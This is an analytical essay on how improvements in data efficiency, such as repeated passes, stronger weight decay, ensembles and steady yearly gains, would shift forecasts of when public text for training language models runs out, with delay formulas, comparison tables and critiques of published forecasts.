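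The compute-heavy recipes look more attractive once additional compute no longer improves ordinary training. Chai and Xiong estimated that with 500 million unique tokens, loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and with a billion tokens, it is lowest at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. Beyond those points, more compute raised the predicted loss however it was divided between model size and epochs. Both runs used about 34 units of compute. In the same proportions, the best ordinary run on 100 trillion tokens would take about 1e29 FLOP. That is twice the compute of the forecast's run, and the trend would reach it only half a year later. Chai and Xiong used one training recipe for all model sizes and epoch counts, whereas Kim and colleagues tuned theirs, and their reference kept improving up to 240 units. On either estimate, within about two years of public text running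 out, developers would have more compute than ordinary training on that text could use. They could use the surplus for stronger regularization and ensembles without giving up a better ordinary model.

The proportions in the table may also be too pessimistic. In Xu and colleagues' law, the best number of parameters per token falls as the amount of text grows. The model-size term and the data term stay in the same ratio when N grows as U^(1/(1+α)), and their fitted exponent of 0.125 implies an α of about 0.14. N then grows as U^0.875, so a model for 100 trillion tokens would need about a fifth as many parameters per token as one for 200 million. With the same number of passes, this would cut the compute for the single large model to about 220 units and for the five-model ensemble to about 2,200. The waits would shrink from 3.0 and 4.7 years to about 1.9 and 3.5. This is a reason to doubt the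 exact dates, but not a firm basis for earlier ones, because it relies on the same fit that gave an implausible floor of 0.31.

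## How many years does a given multiplier add?

A multiplier of 5 postpones exhaustion by a little under two years, because forecast demand for text grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year and so grows fivefold in that time. Even that delay assumes that the gain comes on top of ordinary repetition, holds for trillions of tokens and needs no more compute than developers will have.

### The delay formula

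Suppose the largest training run needs D₀ tokens today and demand grows by g orders of magnitude a year. After t years, it needs D₀ × 10^(gt) tokens, so it reaches the stock S after log10(S/D₀)/g years. If a new method makes each token worth m tokens under the reference recipe, the stock does the work of mS tokens, and demand catches up after log10(mS/D₀)/g years. The difference between the two times is

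delay = log10(m)/g

S and D₀ cancel, so a mistake in the estimated stock changes the exhaustion date but not the delay. The table gives the delay in years at the forecast's central growth rate and at both ends of its 95% interval.

| Multiplier m | g = 0.27 | g = 0.38 | g = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3.75 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5.17 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
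| 100 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 6.3 |

Each additional year of delay requires multiplying data efficiency by the same factor again, because demand grows by that factor every year. At 0.38 OOM per year, a one-year delay requires a multiplier of 2.4, two years 5.8, three years 14, five years 79 and ten years about 6,300. The factor for each year is 3.0 at the fast end of the interval and 1.9 at the slow end.

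The multiplier needed for each added year can also be expressed as a loss. On the rounded curve from the worked example (E = 1.9, β = 0.235), a method with a multiplier of 2.4, which adds one year, must remove 19% of the reference recipe's excess loss over E. Each further year requires removing 19% of what is left. The loss would have to fall from the reference value of 3.75 to 3.41 to add one year, 3.13 to add two and 2.90 to add three. The loss of 3.17 that Kim and colleagues projected for unlimited ensembles would add slightly less than two years.

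When two gains are independent, you can multiply their multipliers, which means adding their delays. Strong weight decay has a measured multiplier of 2.09, which adds 0.8 years. Masked inputs have an extrapolated further multiplier of 1.3, which would add another 0.3 years.

A multiplier of 5 is roughly equivalent to adding all the world's images and videos to the stock of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the images hold the equivalent of about 300 trillion text tokens and the videos about 1,350 trillion, counting 30 tokens for each image or second of video. Adding these to a stock of 400 trillion would multiply it by 5.1. Even if each added token taught a language model as much as a token of text, which is very unlikely, this would delay exhaustion by only 1.9 years.

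### When growth is not constant

The formula treats the stock as fixed. If the stock grows, demand catches up with it more slowly, and the denominator should be g minus the stock's growth rate. If the web grows by 10% a year, the top of the forecast's range, every delay is about an eighth longer. Kim and colleagues assume that web text grows by 3% a year and training compute by a factor of four. Compute-optimal demand for text then doubles every year, and a multiplier of 5.17 adds 2.5 years instead of 1.9.

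Slower growth in demand matters more. In the forecasters' compute-based projection, growth slows after about 2030, so a gain large enough to push exhaustion past that year adds more time than it would at a constant growth rate. Suppose, for illustration, that growth drops from 0.38 to 0.20 OOM a year at the start of 2030. A multiplier of 2 still adds 0.8 years, because the new date falls before the slowdown, but a multiplier of 10 adds 3.4 years instead of 2.6.

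### Checking the formula against the forecast

Villalobos and colleagues vary supply and demand in several places and report how far the date moves, though they never state the delay formula. The table compares the shifts they report with log10(factor)/0.38.

| Change | Factor | Forecasters' answer | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times the optimal tokens per parameter | √5 = 2.2 times more demand | 1 year earlier | 0.9 years earlier |
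| Adding social media and private messages | 3 times more text | About 1.5 years later | 1.3 years later |
| Adding private messages to web text | 1.5 times more text | Less than 1 year later | 0.5 years later |

The formula slightly underestimates the delay for the tripled stock. A delay of 1.5 years would correspond to demand growing by 0.32 OOM a year, which is plausible because the paper's mixed projection grows more slowly than the historical trend in later years.

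They also calculate that if the web grew by 20% a year for a decade instead of 10%, the stock would end up 0.4 orders of magnitude larger, which is only about one year's growth in demand. They therefore consider their result insensitive to the growth of the web, and the same reasoning applies to a one-off gain in data efficiency.

The delay from a multiplier of 5 is also small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast. The published range for exhaustion runs from 2026 to 2032, and a method would need a multiplier of about 190 to move the date by six years. The 90% interval for the stock in the forecasters' summary, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, alone corresponds to a 2.6-year difference in the date.

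### When would a developer use the whole stock?

The formula gives what can be called the matching date, after which the stock, used with the better method, is worth less than the text an unconstrained run would train on. A developer with a better method might use the whole stock well before then, because the compute-optimal way to use a gain in data efficiency is partly to train a larger model.

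To see by how much, put the multiplier into the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(mD)^β

With a compute budget of C = 6ND, the loss is lowest when

αA/N^α = βB/(mD)^β

Replacing N with C/(6D) and solving for D gives

D = (βB/(αA))^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)) × m^(−β/(α+β))

With m = 1, this is the expression that Muennighoff and colleagues use for the compute-optimal amount of text. The last factor is the response to better data efficiency. It makes the date of full use move by

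β/(α+β) × log10(m)/g

If α and β are equal, the fraction is one half, so demand for text falls by a factor of √m instead of m, and the delay is half as long. A multiplier of 5.17 postpones full use by 0.9 years, a multiplier of 10 by 1.3 years and a multiplier of 100 by 2.6 years.

The fraction may not be exactly one half, because the exponents are uncertain. Qin and colleagues fitted an α of 0.283 and a β of 0.435, which gives a fraction of 0.61, and the 95% intervals for the two exponents imply a range of about 0.52 to 0.68. With their central values, a multiplier of 5.17 postpones full use by 1.1 years at the same g. But their exponents also imply that compute-optimal demand for text grows more slowly, by 0.28 OOM a year instead of 0.35 if compute grows fivefold a year. Starting from the same 10 trillion tokens in 2024, demand would then reach the forecast's stock only in late 2029, even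 without any gain in data efficiency.

A developer also doesn't have to choose the compute-optimal split. The table shows three choices for a run at the forecast's exhaustion date, with 5e28 FLOP available and a multiplier of 5 that needs no extra compute. It assumes α and β are both 0.35, close to the Chinchilla fit's parameter exponent of 0.34.

| Choice | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Cut in reducible loss | Delay in full use |
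|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 20 tokens per parameter | 20 trillion | 400 trillion | 5e28 FLOP | 22% | None |
| Find the new optimum | 45 trillion | 179 trillion | 5e28 FLOP | 25% | 0.9 years |
| Keep the model size and the old loss | 20 trillion | 80 trillion | 1e28 FLOP | None | 1.8 years |

Keeping the old ratio gives nearly the whole improvement in loss with a model less than half the size, which costs much less to serve. A developer who already has the text would have little reason to leave more than half of it unused. The date when all public text is in use might therefore hardly change, even if the method works as well as claimed.

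An early date of full use does not by itself mean that a shortage of text is holding models back, because with the better method, a run on the whole stock learns as much as a reference run on five times the text. The matching date is a better guide to whether there is such a shortage, though the date of full use better indicates when developers will start looking hard for more text.

### Methods that use more compute

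The halved delay applies to methods that use no extra compute per distinct token. Most methods with large measured multipliers use extra compute because they make extra passes, train several models, or both.

If a method needs k times as much compute as one pass with a model of the same size, the budget is C = 6kND, and for equal exponents the optimal amount of text falls by a factor of √(km). For m = 4 and k = 16, compute-optimal demand would fall by a factor of eight, an apparent delay of 2.4 years, but most of that reduction comes from the method using compute that would otherwise go to a larger model or more text. The method multiplies compute efficiency by m/k, here one quarter, so a developer with enough fresh text would get a lower loss from the reference recipe.

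Developers therefore have no reason to adopt a method with m below k until they are short of text. With ordinary repetition, for example, four passes take four times the compute of one and are worth at most about four times the text, so fresh text of the same quality is always at least as good. On the forecast's trend line, a single-pass training run would need all 100 trillion tokens of good public text in the second half of 2026. Repetition doesn't change that date, but it lets developers keep pace with the trend for another 1.6 years using the same text. The forecast's exhaustion date of 2028 includes those extra years, so it is a matching date.

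Ensembles can also postpone the matching date, but a developer would use one only after the fresh text was gone. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained used 47 times as much compute as the reference and was worth 3.75 times as much text.

### How far behind would models fall?

Missing the matching date does not stop progress, because developers can still train larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, with a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens, this could keep progress going at a slowing rate for three to six more years, as compute grows by another factor of 100 to 1,000.

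The gap in loss between a text-limited run and one with unlimited text grows only gradually. Suppose that, in orders of magnitude, compute keeps growing twice as fast as text demand, and that both exponents are 0.35. One year after text runs out, a developer who puts all new compute into a larger model has a reducible loss about 5% higher than with unlimited text. The gap is 19% after two years and 45% after three.

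By this measure, a small multiplier adds more time than the delay formula predicts. With m = 2, a developer would match the unconstrained run for about two years instead of 0.8, because the larger model makes up for the missing text. This calculation is optimistic because the model would by then have about 33 times as many parameters as the one trained when public text runs out, and the Chinchilla law has no term for overfitting. Strong weight decay did keep such oversized models improving in Kim and colleagues' experiments, but only on small corpora.

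A multiplier also lowers the loss at which progress levels off. With unlimited parameters, the remaining excess over E is B/(mS)^β, so with β = 0.35 a multiplier of 2 lowers that excess by 22% and a multiplier of 5 lowers it by 43%. This reduction remains after demand has caught up and the delay has ended.

### Gains that the stock already includes

It is easy to overstate the delay by counting repetition twice. Villalobos and colleagues' summary describes the stock of text as already "quality and repetition adjusted", and a multiplier measured against a single pass over the data includes the gain from repetition again.

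A multiplier measured against a baseline trained on a single pass through its text should be divided by about 4, the forecast's allowance for repetition, before it is used in the formula. Q Labs announced a tenfold gain over such a baseline. Applying the full tenfold gain to S would postpone exhaustion by 2.6 years, but dividing it by 4 leaves a multiplier of 2.5, which adds only 1.0 years. With the same correction, the later record of 12.9 adds 1.3 years instead of 2.9.

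Kim and colleagues also tuned the number of passes in their reference recipe, so their multipliers for web text don't need this correction. Their multiplier of 3.75 can be applied on top of S and adds 1.5 years, if repetition at that scale helps as much as the forecast assumes. Their multiplier of 17.5 for mathematics can't be applied this way, because part of that gain comes from repetition.

Better filtering raises the same problem. The lower end of the forecast's estimate of usable web text comes from an experiment by Marion and colleagues, in which a model did best when trained on a selected tenth of the original data. The estimate therefore already includes a gain from discarding the worst text. That gain would be small in any case. Villalobos and colleagues cite one study in which data selection helped about as much as having 20% more text, which would add 0.2 years, and another in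 which it helped less than tripling the data, which would add 1.3 years.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python into the training data could double the effective amount of text, even for models tested only on natural-language tasks. A multiplier of 2 would add 0.8 years. But the method requires as much code as text, so doubling 100 trillion tokens of text would take another 100 trillion tokens of code. Microsoft AI's whole collection of text and code was 29.2 trillion tokens. Some public code is probably counted in the stock already, since it is on the web.

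The correction can also go the other way. If repetition is worth less than the forecast assumes, S is too large before anyone adds a new method. Replacing the 3.3 from the largest four-pass run of 2023 with the 1.5 that Qin and colleagues' law allows at 100 billion parameters brings exhaustion forward by

log10(3.3/1.5)/0.38 = 0.9 years

The date moves 1.1 years earlier than it would be under the forecast's own allowance of about 4, from early 2028 to early 2027. A new method would then need a multiplier of 2.7 to restore the original date.

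### Low, middle and high cases

A useful scenario has to consider the value of repetition and the gain from a better recipe together, because strong weight decay helps largely by making additional passes over the data more useful. The table starts from 100 trillion good tokens and uses the forecast's trend, which begins at 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and grows by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year.

| Case | Value of repetition | Gain on top | Equivalent fresh text | Matching date |
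|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5 | None | 150 trillion tokens | Early 2027 |
| Middle | 2.5 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 300 to 400 trillion tokens | End of 2027 to early 2028 |
| High | 4 | 3.75 | 1,500 trillion tokens | Second half of 2029 |

**The low case** follows Qin and colleagues, who tuned weight decay in their experiments, so the multiplier of 1.5 already includes most of what stronger regularization could add. This case is possible but not the most likely, because it extrapolates their law a long way.

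**The middle case** uses 2.5 for repetition with ordinary training at 100 billion parameters, the midpoint of the 2 to 3 range that seems most reasonable. Since the forecast's run makes only four passes over its text, a method that only prevents overfitting can't have a multiplier above 4/2.5, or 1.6. The better recipe adds between 0.2 and 0.5 years, but most or all of that offsets the forecast's generous allowance for repetition.

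The lower end of that range may be closer to the truth in 2028. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay helps only when compute is plentiful relative to text. With 250 million unique tokens, their law predicts that it starts to help at 3.2e18 FLOP, about 170 times the compute of one compute-optimal pass. At three times that compute, the model with strong weight decay had a lower perplexity (20.3) than the model with the usual setting (23.1). With 500 million tokens, the threshold was about 130 times the compute of one pass.

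The forecast's training run at the exhaustion date has only 16 times the compute of one pass over 100 trillion tokens. If the break-even point stays in the same proportion to the compute of one pass, weight decay of that strength would start to help about a year and a half after that date. A smaller increase in weight decay could help sooner, because the best setting in the experiments rose gradually with compute.

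**The high case** assumes that repeating data helps as much as the forecast allows and that the best measured ensemble keeps its multiplier at web scale. The evidence comes from small corpora, where Kim and colleagues and Q Labs found similar gains over ordinary repetition. Using the extrapolated multiplier of 5.17 instead of 3.75 would move the date from late 2029 to early 2030.

The main objection to the high case is the amount of compute it needs. If compute grows fourfold a year, developers would not have enough to train this ensemble on 100 trillion tokens until 4.7 years after the stock of text runs out. At that rate, demand for text doubles each year, so a run with unlimited text would by then use about 26 times the stock. An ensemble worth 3.75 times the text would improve the models, but far too late to keep them level with such a run. The high case therefore also requires someone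 to find a way to get the same gain with much less compute.

All three dates depend on demand following the trend line, but the largest disclosed training sets are now well below it. If those sets are typical of the frontier, all three dates should be later. The gaps between the dates would stay the same if demand returned to its old growth rate and widen if growth remained slow.

A tenfold gain on top of repetition would move exhaustion to late 2030. No experiment on web text has shown one.

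## What if data efficiency improves every year, and what have forecasts assumed?

A single new method delays the exhaustion of public text only until demand catches up. Improvement that continues every year can delay it much longer, because it offsets part of the growth in demand. If data efficiency grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, exhaustion would come in late 2032 instead of 2028, and at 0.38 orders of magnitude a year it would never come. The dates in the best-known forecasts don't account for yearly improvement, and the historical study they rely on isn't enough to determine how fast data efficiency has grown.

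### The formula for steady gains

Let q be the yearly growth in data efficiency, in orders of magnitude, on top of the ordinary repetition that S already includes. With a q of 0.1, each token is worth 1.26 times as much every year, and with a q of 0.3 its worth doubles. After t years, the stock does the work of S × 10^(qt) tokens under the starting recipe, while demand has grown to D₀ × 10^(gt). The two are equal when

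t = log10(S/D₀)/(g − q)

The forecast starts from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and assumes a stock of 400 trillion, so the numerator is 1.6. The table gives the number of years from 2024 until the stock runs out, for the central growth rate of demand and for both ends of its 95% interval.

| Yearly gain q | g = 0.27 | g = 0.38 | g = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
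| 0.2 | 23 | 8.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | Never | 20 | 8.9 |
| 0.4 | Never | Never | 20 |

At the central growth rate, the dates are early 2028, late 2029, late 2032 and 2044. The date becomes very sensitive as q approaches g, and nobody knows either rate to within 0.02. Near q = 0, raising q by 0.02 moves the date by less than three months, but at q = 0.3 the same change moves it by almost seven years.

Uncertainty about the stock also matters more as q rises. The run-out dates for stocks of 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens are 2.6 years apart when q is zero, 5.6 years apart when it is 0.2 and 12.5 years apart when it is 0.3.

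### How much improvement would that take?

A steady rate sounds modest, but it has to add up to a large multiplier by the time demand catches up:

m = 10^(qt) = (S/D₀)^(q/(g − q))

With q at 0.1, methods in late 2029 must get as much from each token of text as 2024 methods got from 3.7 tokens. Kim and colleagues measured a similar multiplier, 3.75, for their best ensemble on 200 million tokens, so even this slow rate requires their gain to hold at web scale and at an affordable cost. The multiplier must reach 60 by late 2032 with q at 0.2, and a million by 2044 with q at 0.3.

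A multiplier of a million is hard to believe. No method can learn a fact from text that neither contains nor implies it, so m must have an upper limit, though nobody knows what it is. If the limit is M, demand catches up after log10(MS/D₀)/g years at the latest. Text would run out no later than the end of 2030 with a limit of 10, and no later than 2033 with a limit of 100, however fast the gains arrived. "Never" in the table therefore holds only while the gains continue.

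The formula also sets an easy standard. It compares training on the stock with each year's newest methods to an imaginary run that has unlimited text but still uses the 2024 recipe. A real run with unlimited text would also use the newest methods.

The forecast's 0.38 OOM a year is the growth of real training sets, which developers collected while their methods were already improving. Suppose data efficiency rose by 0.2 OOM a year during that time. Effective data then grew by 0.58 OOM a year. Once a developer has used the whole stock, only the 0.2 OOM from data efficiency is left, about a third of the earlier pace. Progress would slow around 2028, even though the formula gives late 2032. Keeping the earlier pace on a fixed stock would require data efficiency to rise by 0.58 OOM a year instead of 0.2.

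### Effective data and effective parameters

The rate that forecasters usually cite comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on at least one of three standard collections of text, and estimated how much less compute newer methods need to reach the same loss. For this they gave each model an effective size and an effective amount of data. In orders of magnitude, these are

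N_eff = N × 10^(pt) and D_eff = D × 10^(qt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference year, and p is the yearly growth in parameter efficiency. Putting both into the Chinchilla law gives

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

The researchers left out the irreducible loss E because they could not estimate it precisely from their data. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, compute efficiency grows by p + q orders of magnitude a year.

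"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or 0.43 orders of magnitude a year (0.25 to 0.80). Combining its ten best statistical models gives a central estimate of 7.8 months, so the total rate does not depend much on the choice of model. But the exhaustion date depends only on q.

The fit gives q as the ratio of two trends. On the central estimates, the data term in the loss falls by 3.5% a year when the amount of data stays the same, and doubling the data lowers it by 2.7%. A year of progress therefore has the same effect as slightly more than one doubling, or about 2.5 times as much data, which makes q 0.39. The same calculation for parameters gives a p of only 0.03.

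Taken literally, a q of 0.39 means public text never runs out, but Ho and colleagues could not distinguish either yearly trend from zero at the usual 5% level. If the effect of doubling the data is held at its central value, the 95% interval for the yearly trend in the data term corresponds to a q between about −0.02 and 0.87.

The total is much more certain than its parts because the errors in the two parts offset each other. Both terms in the formula fall over time, so either can account for a newer model's lower loss. The researchers refitted the formula to 1,000 random resamples of their data. When one yearly trend came out high, the other tended to come out low, but their sum was positive in 95% of the resamples.

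The researchers also ran several alternative fits to check the total, and published the coefficients. The table shows the yearly rates that follow from those coefficients.

| Version of the fit | Parameters, p | Data, q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred fit | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| With an irreducible loss | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Allowing for similar results within a paper | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
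| With a separate term for the transformer | −0.19 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Counting repeated tokens in D | −0.22 | 1.36 | 1.14 |

The first three versions give nearly the same sum, but public text runs out in 2034 if q is 0.22 and never runs out if q is 0.39. The last two are implausible because they require data efficiency to grow by a factor of 7 or 23 a year while models use their parameters less and less well. These data can't separate the two kinds of progress.

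Ho and colleagues also estimate how much each cause contributed to the improvement between particular pairs of models. Between an early network from 2012 and GPT-3, they attribute 16.8% of the improvement to data efficiency and 2.1% to parameter efficiency. These shares are not independent evidence for a large q, because they depend on the same uncertain coefficients.

### What else is in the measured rate?

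Even a precise estimate from this method would be too high for the exhaustion formula, because it would include gains that don't make the stock of text last longer.

The preferred fit counts each text in a training set once, however many times the model trains on it. If later developers made more passes over their text, the benefit would appear in the fit as data efficiency. Applying that estimate to the forecast would then count the benefit twice, because the forecast's stock of text already includes an allowance for repetition. The alternative fit counts repeats and avoids this problem, but it gives the implausible result in the last row of the table. It also excludes around 90 models whose number of passes is unknown.

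Ho and colleagues say they can't distinguish better use of data from better data. A developer who filters out junk needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, and their fit counts that saving as progress. But the forecast counts only well-filtered text, so its estimate of the stock already reflects most of the gain from filtering.

Another complication is that models can now use more of the preceding text when they predict the next token, which lowers their test loss without making training more data-efficient. By the paper's rough calculation, the yearly drop in loss from longer context could be 10 to 60% as large as the drop from all the algorithmic progress the researchers measured.

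The steady rate is also an average over uneven steps. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, alone gave the same gain as using about 7 times as much compute, or nearly two years of average progress, though the interval runs from 3 to 46 times. Extrapolating the trend gives a 22,000-fold saving in compute between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues note that their data don't directly show even a 10,000-fold saving. Some methods may work well only at the scale for which researchers developed them, and the same difficulty applies to extending a multiplier from 200 million tokens to 100 trillion.

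Research on other kinds of AI does not settle the question. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu found that compute efficiency doubled about every nine months, almost the same rate as for language. But Ho and colleagues note that most of this progress saved compute, not data. If language models were similar, q would be below 0.2. Dorner found in 2021 that the number of training examples needed by systems that learn to play games halved every 5 to 18 months, or 0.2 to 0.7 OOM a year. This measures data efficiency directly, but these systems learn by trial and error from games they play themselves, and the methods that helped them have no obvious equivalent for a model trained on web pages.

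### How a compute saving divides

Suppose compute efficiency grows by 0.4 OOM a year, or about 2.5 times. If all of that gain comes from using data better, q is 0.4. If the gain is split evenly between data and parameters, each token and each parameter becomes worth 1.58 times as much each year, and q is 0.2.

The split between data efficiency and parameter efficiency also determines when developers would want to use the whole stock. Data efficiency lowers the compute-optimal demand for text, and parameter efficiency raises it. When the two exponents in the scaling law are equal, demand grows by g − (q − p)/2 instead of g. The table shows five ways to divide 0.4 OOM, assuming that demand would grow by g = 0.38 with an unchanged recipe. The matching date comes from the formula for steady gains.

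| Share from data efficiency | q | Matching date | Full use of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.4 | Never | Late 2032 |
| Three quarters | 0.3 | 2044 | Late 2029 |
| Half | 0.2 | Late 2032 | Early 2028 |
| A quarter | 0.1 | Late 2029 | Spring 2027 |
| None | 0 | Early 2028 | Late 2026 |

If the saving is split evenly, the two effects on demand cancel, and developers would use the whole stock in 2028, the same year as if their methods had not improved. If more than half of the saving comes from parameters, they would use it sooner.

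The Chinchilla law is an example of progress that saved compute but increased the demand for text. Before it, developers followed an older scaling law that favoured large models with relatively little data, and GPT-3 was trained on only about 1.7 tokens per parameter. Ho and colleagues calculate that switching to the Chinchilla proportions cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of between 1.75 and 4, with larger savings at larger scales. But at a fixed compute budget, moving from GPT-3's 1.7 tokens per parameter to Chinchilla's 20 takes 3.4 times as much text. A forecaster who treated the compute saving as a gain in data efficiency would have moved the exhaustion date later, when it should have moved earlier.

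### Can contest records give a yearly rate?

Experiments that train old and new recipes on the same text would give a better estimate of q. Q Labs' Slowrun contest does something close to this. Between late February and 19 March 2026, its record multiplier rose from 3.9 to 10.1, or by 0.41 OOM in about three weeks. If that pace continued for a year, the multiplier would grow by 7 OOM, or a factor of ten million.

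The later records show why extrapolating the early rate over a full year would be a mistake. From 19 March to 23 April, the multiplier rose from 10.1 to 12.1, or about 0.8 OOM a year. By June, it had reached 12.9, a rate of between 0.15 and 0.26 OOM a year since 23 April, depending on the day in June. The estimated yearly rate fell by a factor of nearly 30 or more within four months. Two sources of improvement do not repeat every year. Contestants first applied methods other researchers had already published, and then had to find new ones. They also took some time to learn how to use an enormous compute budget for 100 million tokens.

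The slowest of these rates is not an estimate of q either, because the contest has run for less than a year, on one small corpus, and with far more compute per token than anyone could afford for the whole web.

Comparing the contest with earlier work shows no clear trend. Without the gain from repetition, the June 2026 record is a multiplier of about 3.2, slightly less than the 3.75 that Kim and colleagues measured in 2025. The experiments differ too much for this to show that progress has stopped, but the two numbers don't support a growth rate of 0.2 or 0.4 OOM a year either.

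To estimate a usable yearly rate of improvement, researchers would need to test the best methods from several years on the same corpora, with the same compute per token and against the same well-tuned reference. The corpora would also have to span a wide range of sizes, so researchers could see whether the yearly gain shrinks as corpora get larger.

### What did the forecasts assume?

In the 2022 version of their forecast, Villalobos and colleagues set q to zero. They listed better data efficiency first among the reasons their dates might be wrong, and called it particularly likely because other areas of AI had already seen large gains, for example in learning Atari games from limited play. But they thought data efficiency was too poorly understood to forecast in detail. In the abstract, they warn that growth might slow unless data efficiency is "drastically improved" or developers find new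 sources.

A small q would have changed that forecast considerably. Its training sets doubled every 15.8 months, or grew by 0.23 OOM a year. Its central estimates were 2 trillion words for the largest training set and about 740 trillion words for all text, including low-quality text. With those numbers, a q of 0.1 delays the date when all text runs out by about nine years. It delays the date for high-quality text, with a stock of 9 trillion words, by about two years. The same yearly gain causes a longer delay when the original date is further away, because the gain has more time to accumulate.

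The 2024 version also leaves steady gains in data efficiency out of the projection, although it includes repetition as a one-off factor in the stock. Villalobos and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues for a compute saving of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.8. They say better use of data accounts for part of this saving, but they don't know how much. They think it possible that data efficiency is growing fast enough to make up for the exhausted stock. They are more confident in their conclusion, where they expect developers to overcome the bottleneck "after accounting for steady improvements in data efficiency", along with transfer from other data and synthetic text.

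The paper never does that accounting in numbers. For data efficiency alone to keep up with demand growth of 0.38 OOM a year, it would have to account for 95% of a 0.4 OOM saving. If it accounts for half, the interval the paper cites for the saving gives a q between 0.05 and 0.4, and public text runs out anywhere from late 2028 to never. The optimistic conclusion may still be right, but most of the support for it has to come from transfer and synthetic text. The paper calls for research to measure how fast data efficiency grows.

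Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) uses a simpler calculation. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web has about 500 trillion, roughly 30 times as many. A compute-optimal run on all of it would take about 900 times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, demand for text doubles every year (0.30 orders of magnitude), and developers reach this "data wall" in about five years.

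To get past the limit on public text, Epoch AI adds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, these contribute about 400 trillion tokens. After allowing for filtering, repeated passes and uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch AI estimates a total of between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion effective tokens. It excludes synthetic text, which it considers too uncertain, and the only gain in data efficiency it includes is repetition. It does allow for better algorithms when it estimates how long training runs will last. Applying an even split of 0.4 OOM to the text as well would move the date when public text runs out from about five years away to about fifteen.

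The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for policymakers, estimates that training data grows tenfold every three years and concludes that demand could exhaust human-written internet text by 2030. It expects enough data overall for scaling to continue until then. The next part of the report says that algorithmic progress has halved the compute needed to train a language model to a given level about every eight months, but the report does not connect the two trends. If half of that saving came from data efficiency, the time left before exhaustion would be about three times as long.

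For the text never to run out, q would have to grow at least as fast as demand. This break-even rate differs between forecasts because they project different growth in demand.

| Forecast | Data efficiency in the projection | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | None | 0.23 |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | Repetition, as a one-off factor | 0.38 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Repetition, as a one-off factor | 0.30 |
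| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | None | 0.33 |

These thresholds all fall within the range of q that the historical data allow, so a forecaster who includes steady gains can get almost any date by choosing a value for q.

### Would scarcity speed up the gains?

Past rates might also be a poor guide because developers had little reason to save text while it was plentiful. A commenter in the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* expects text to fall short by 2030 even with repetition, but is far from certain. The prediction bases data efficiency on published research that almost always assumed unlimited data. A few years of deliberate work on the problem might let companies avoid the shortfall, at least until 2030.

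The experiments with small corpora give this argument some support. Kim and colleagues doubled the value of their text largely by raising one setting that most developers hadn't changed since GPT-3. But researchers can correct a neglected setting only once, and doing so doesn't imply that they will find another gain every two years.

Data scarcity could also slow algorithmic progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds no clear evidence that algorithmic efficiency will depart from its historical rate of doubling every eight months, provided that compute and data keep growing at their past rates. Data will not meet that condition once public text runs out, so if researchers find better methods partly by training on ever larger datasets, a forecast can't assume that the old rate of improvement will continue.
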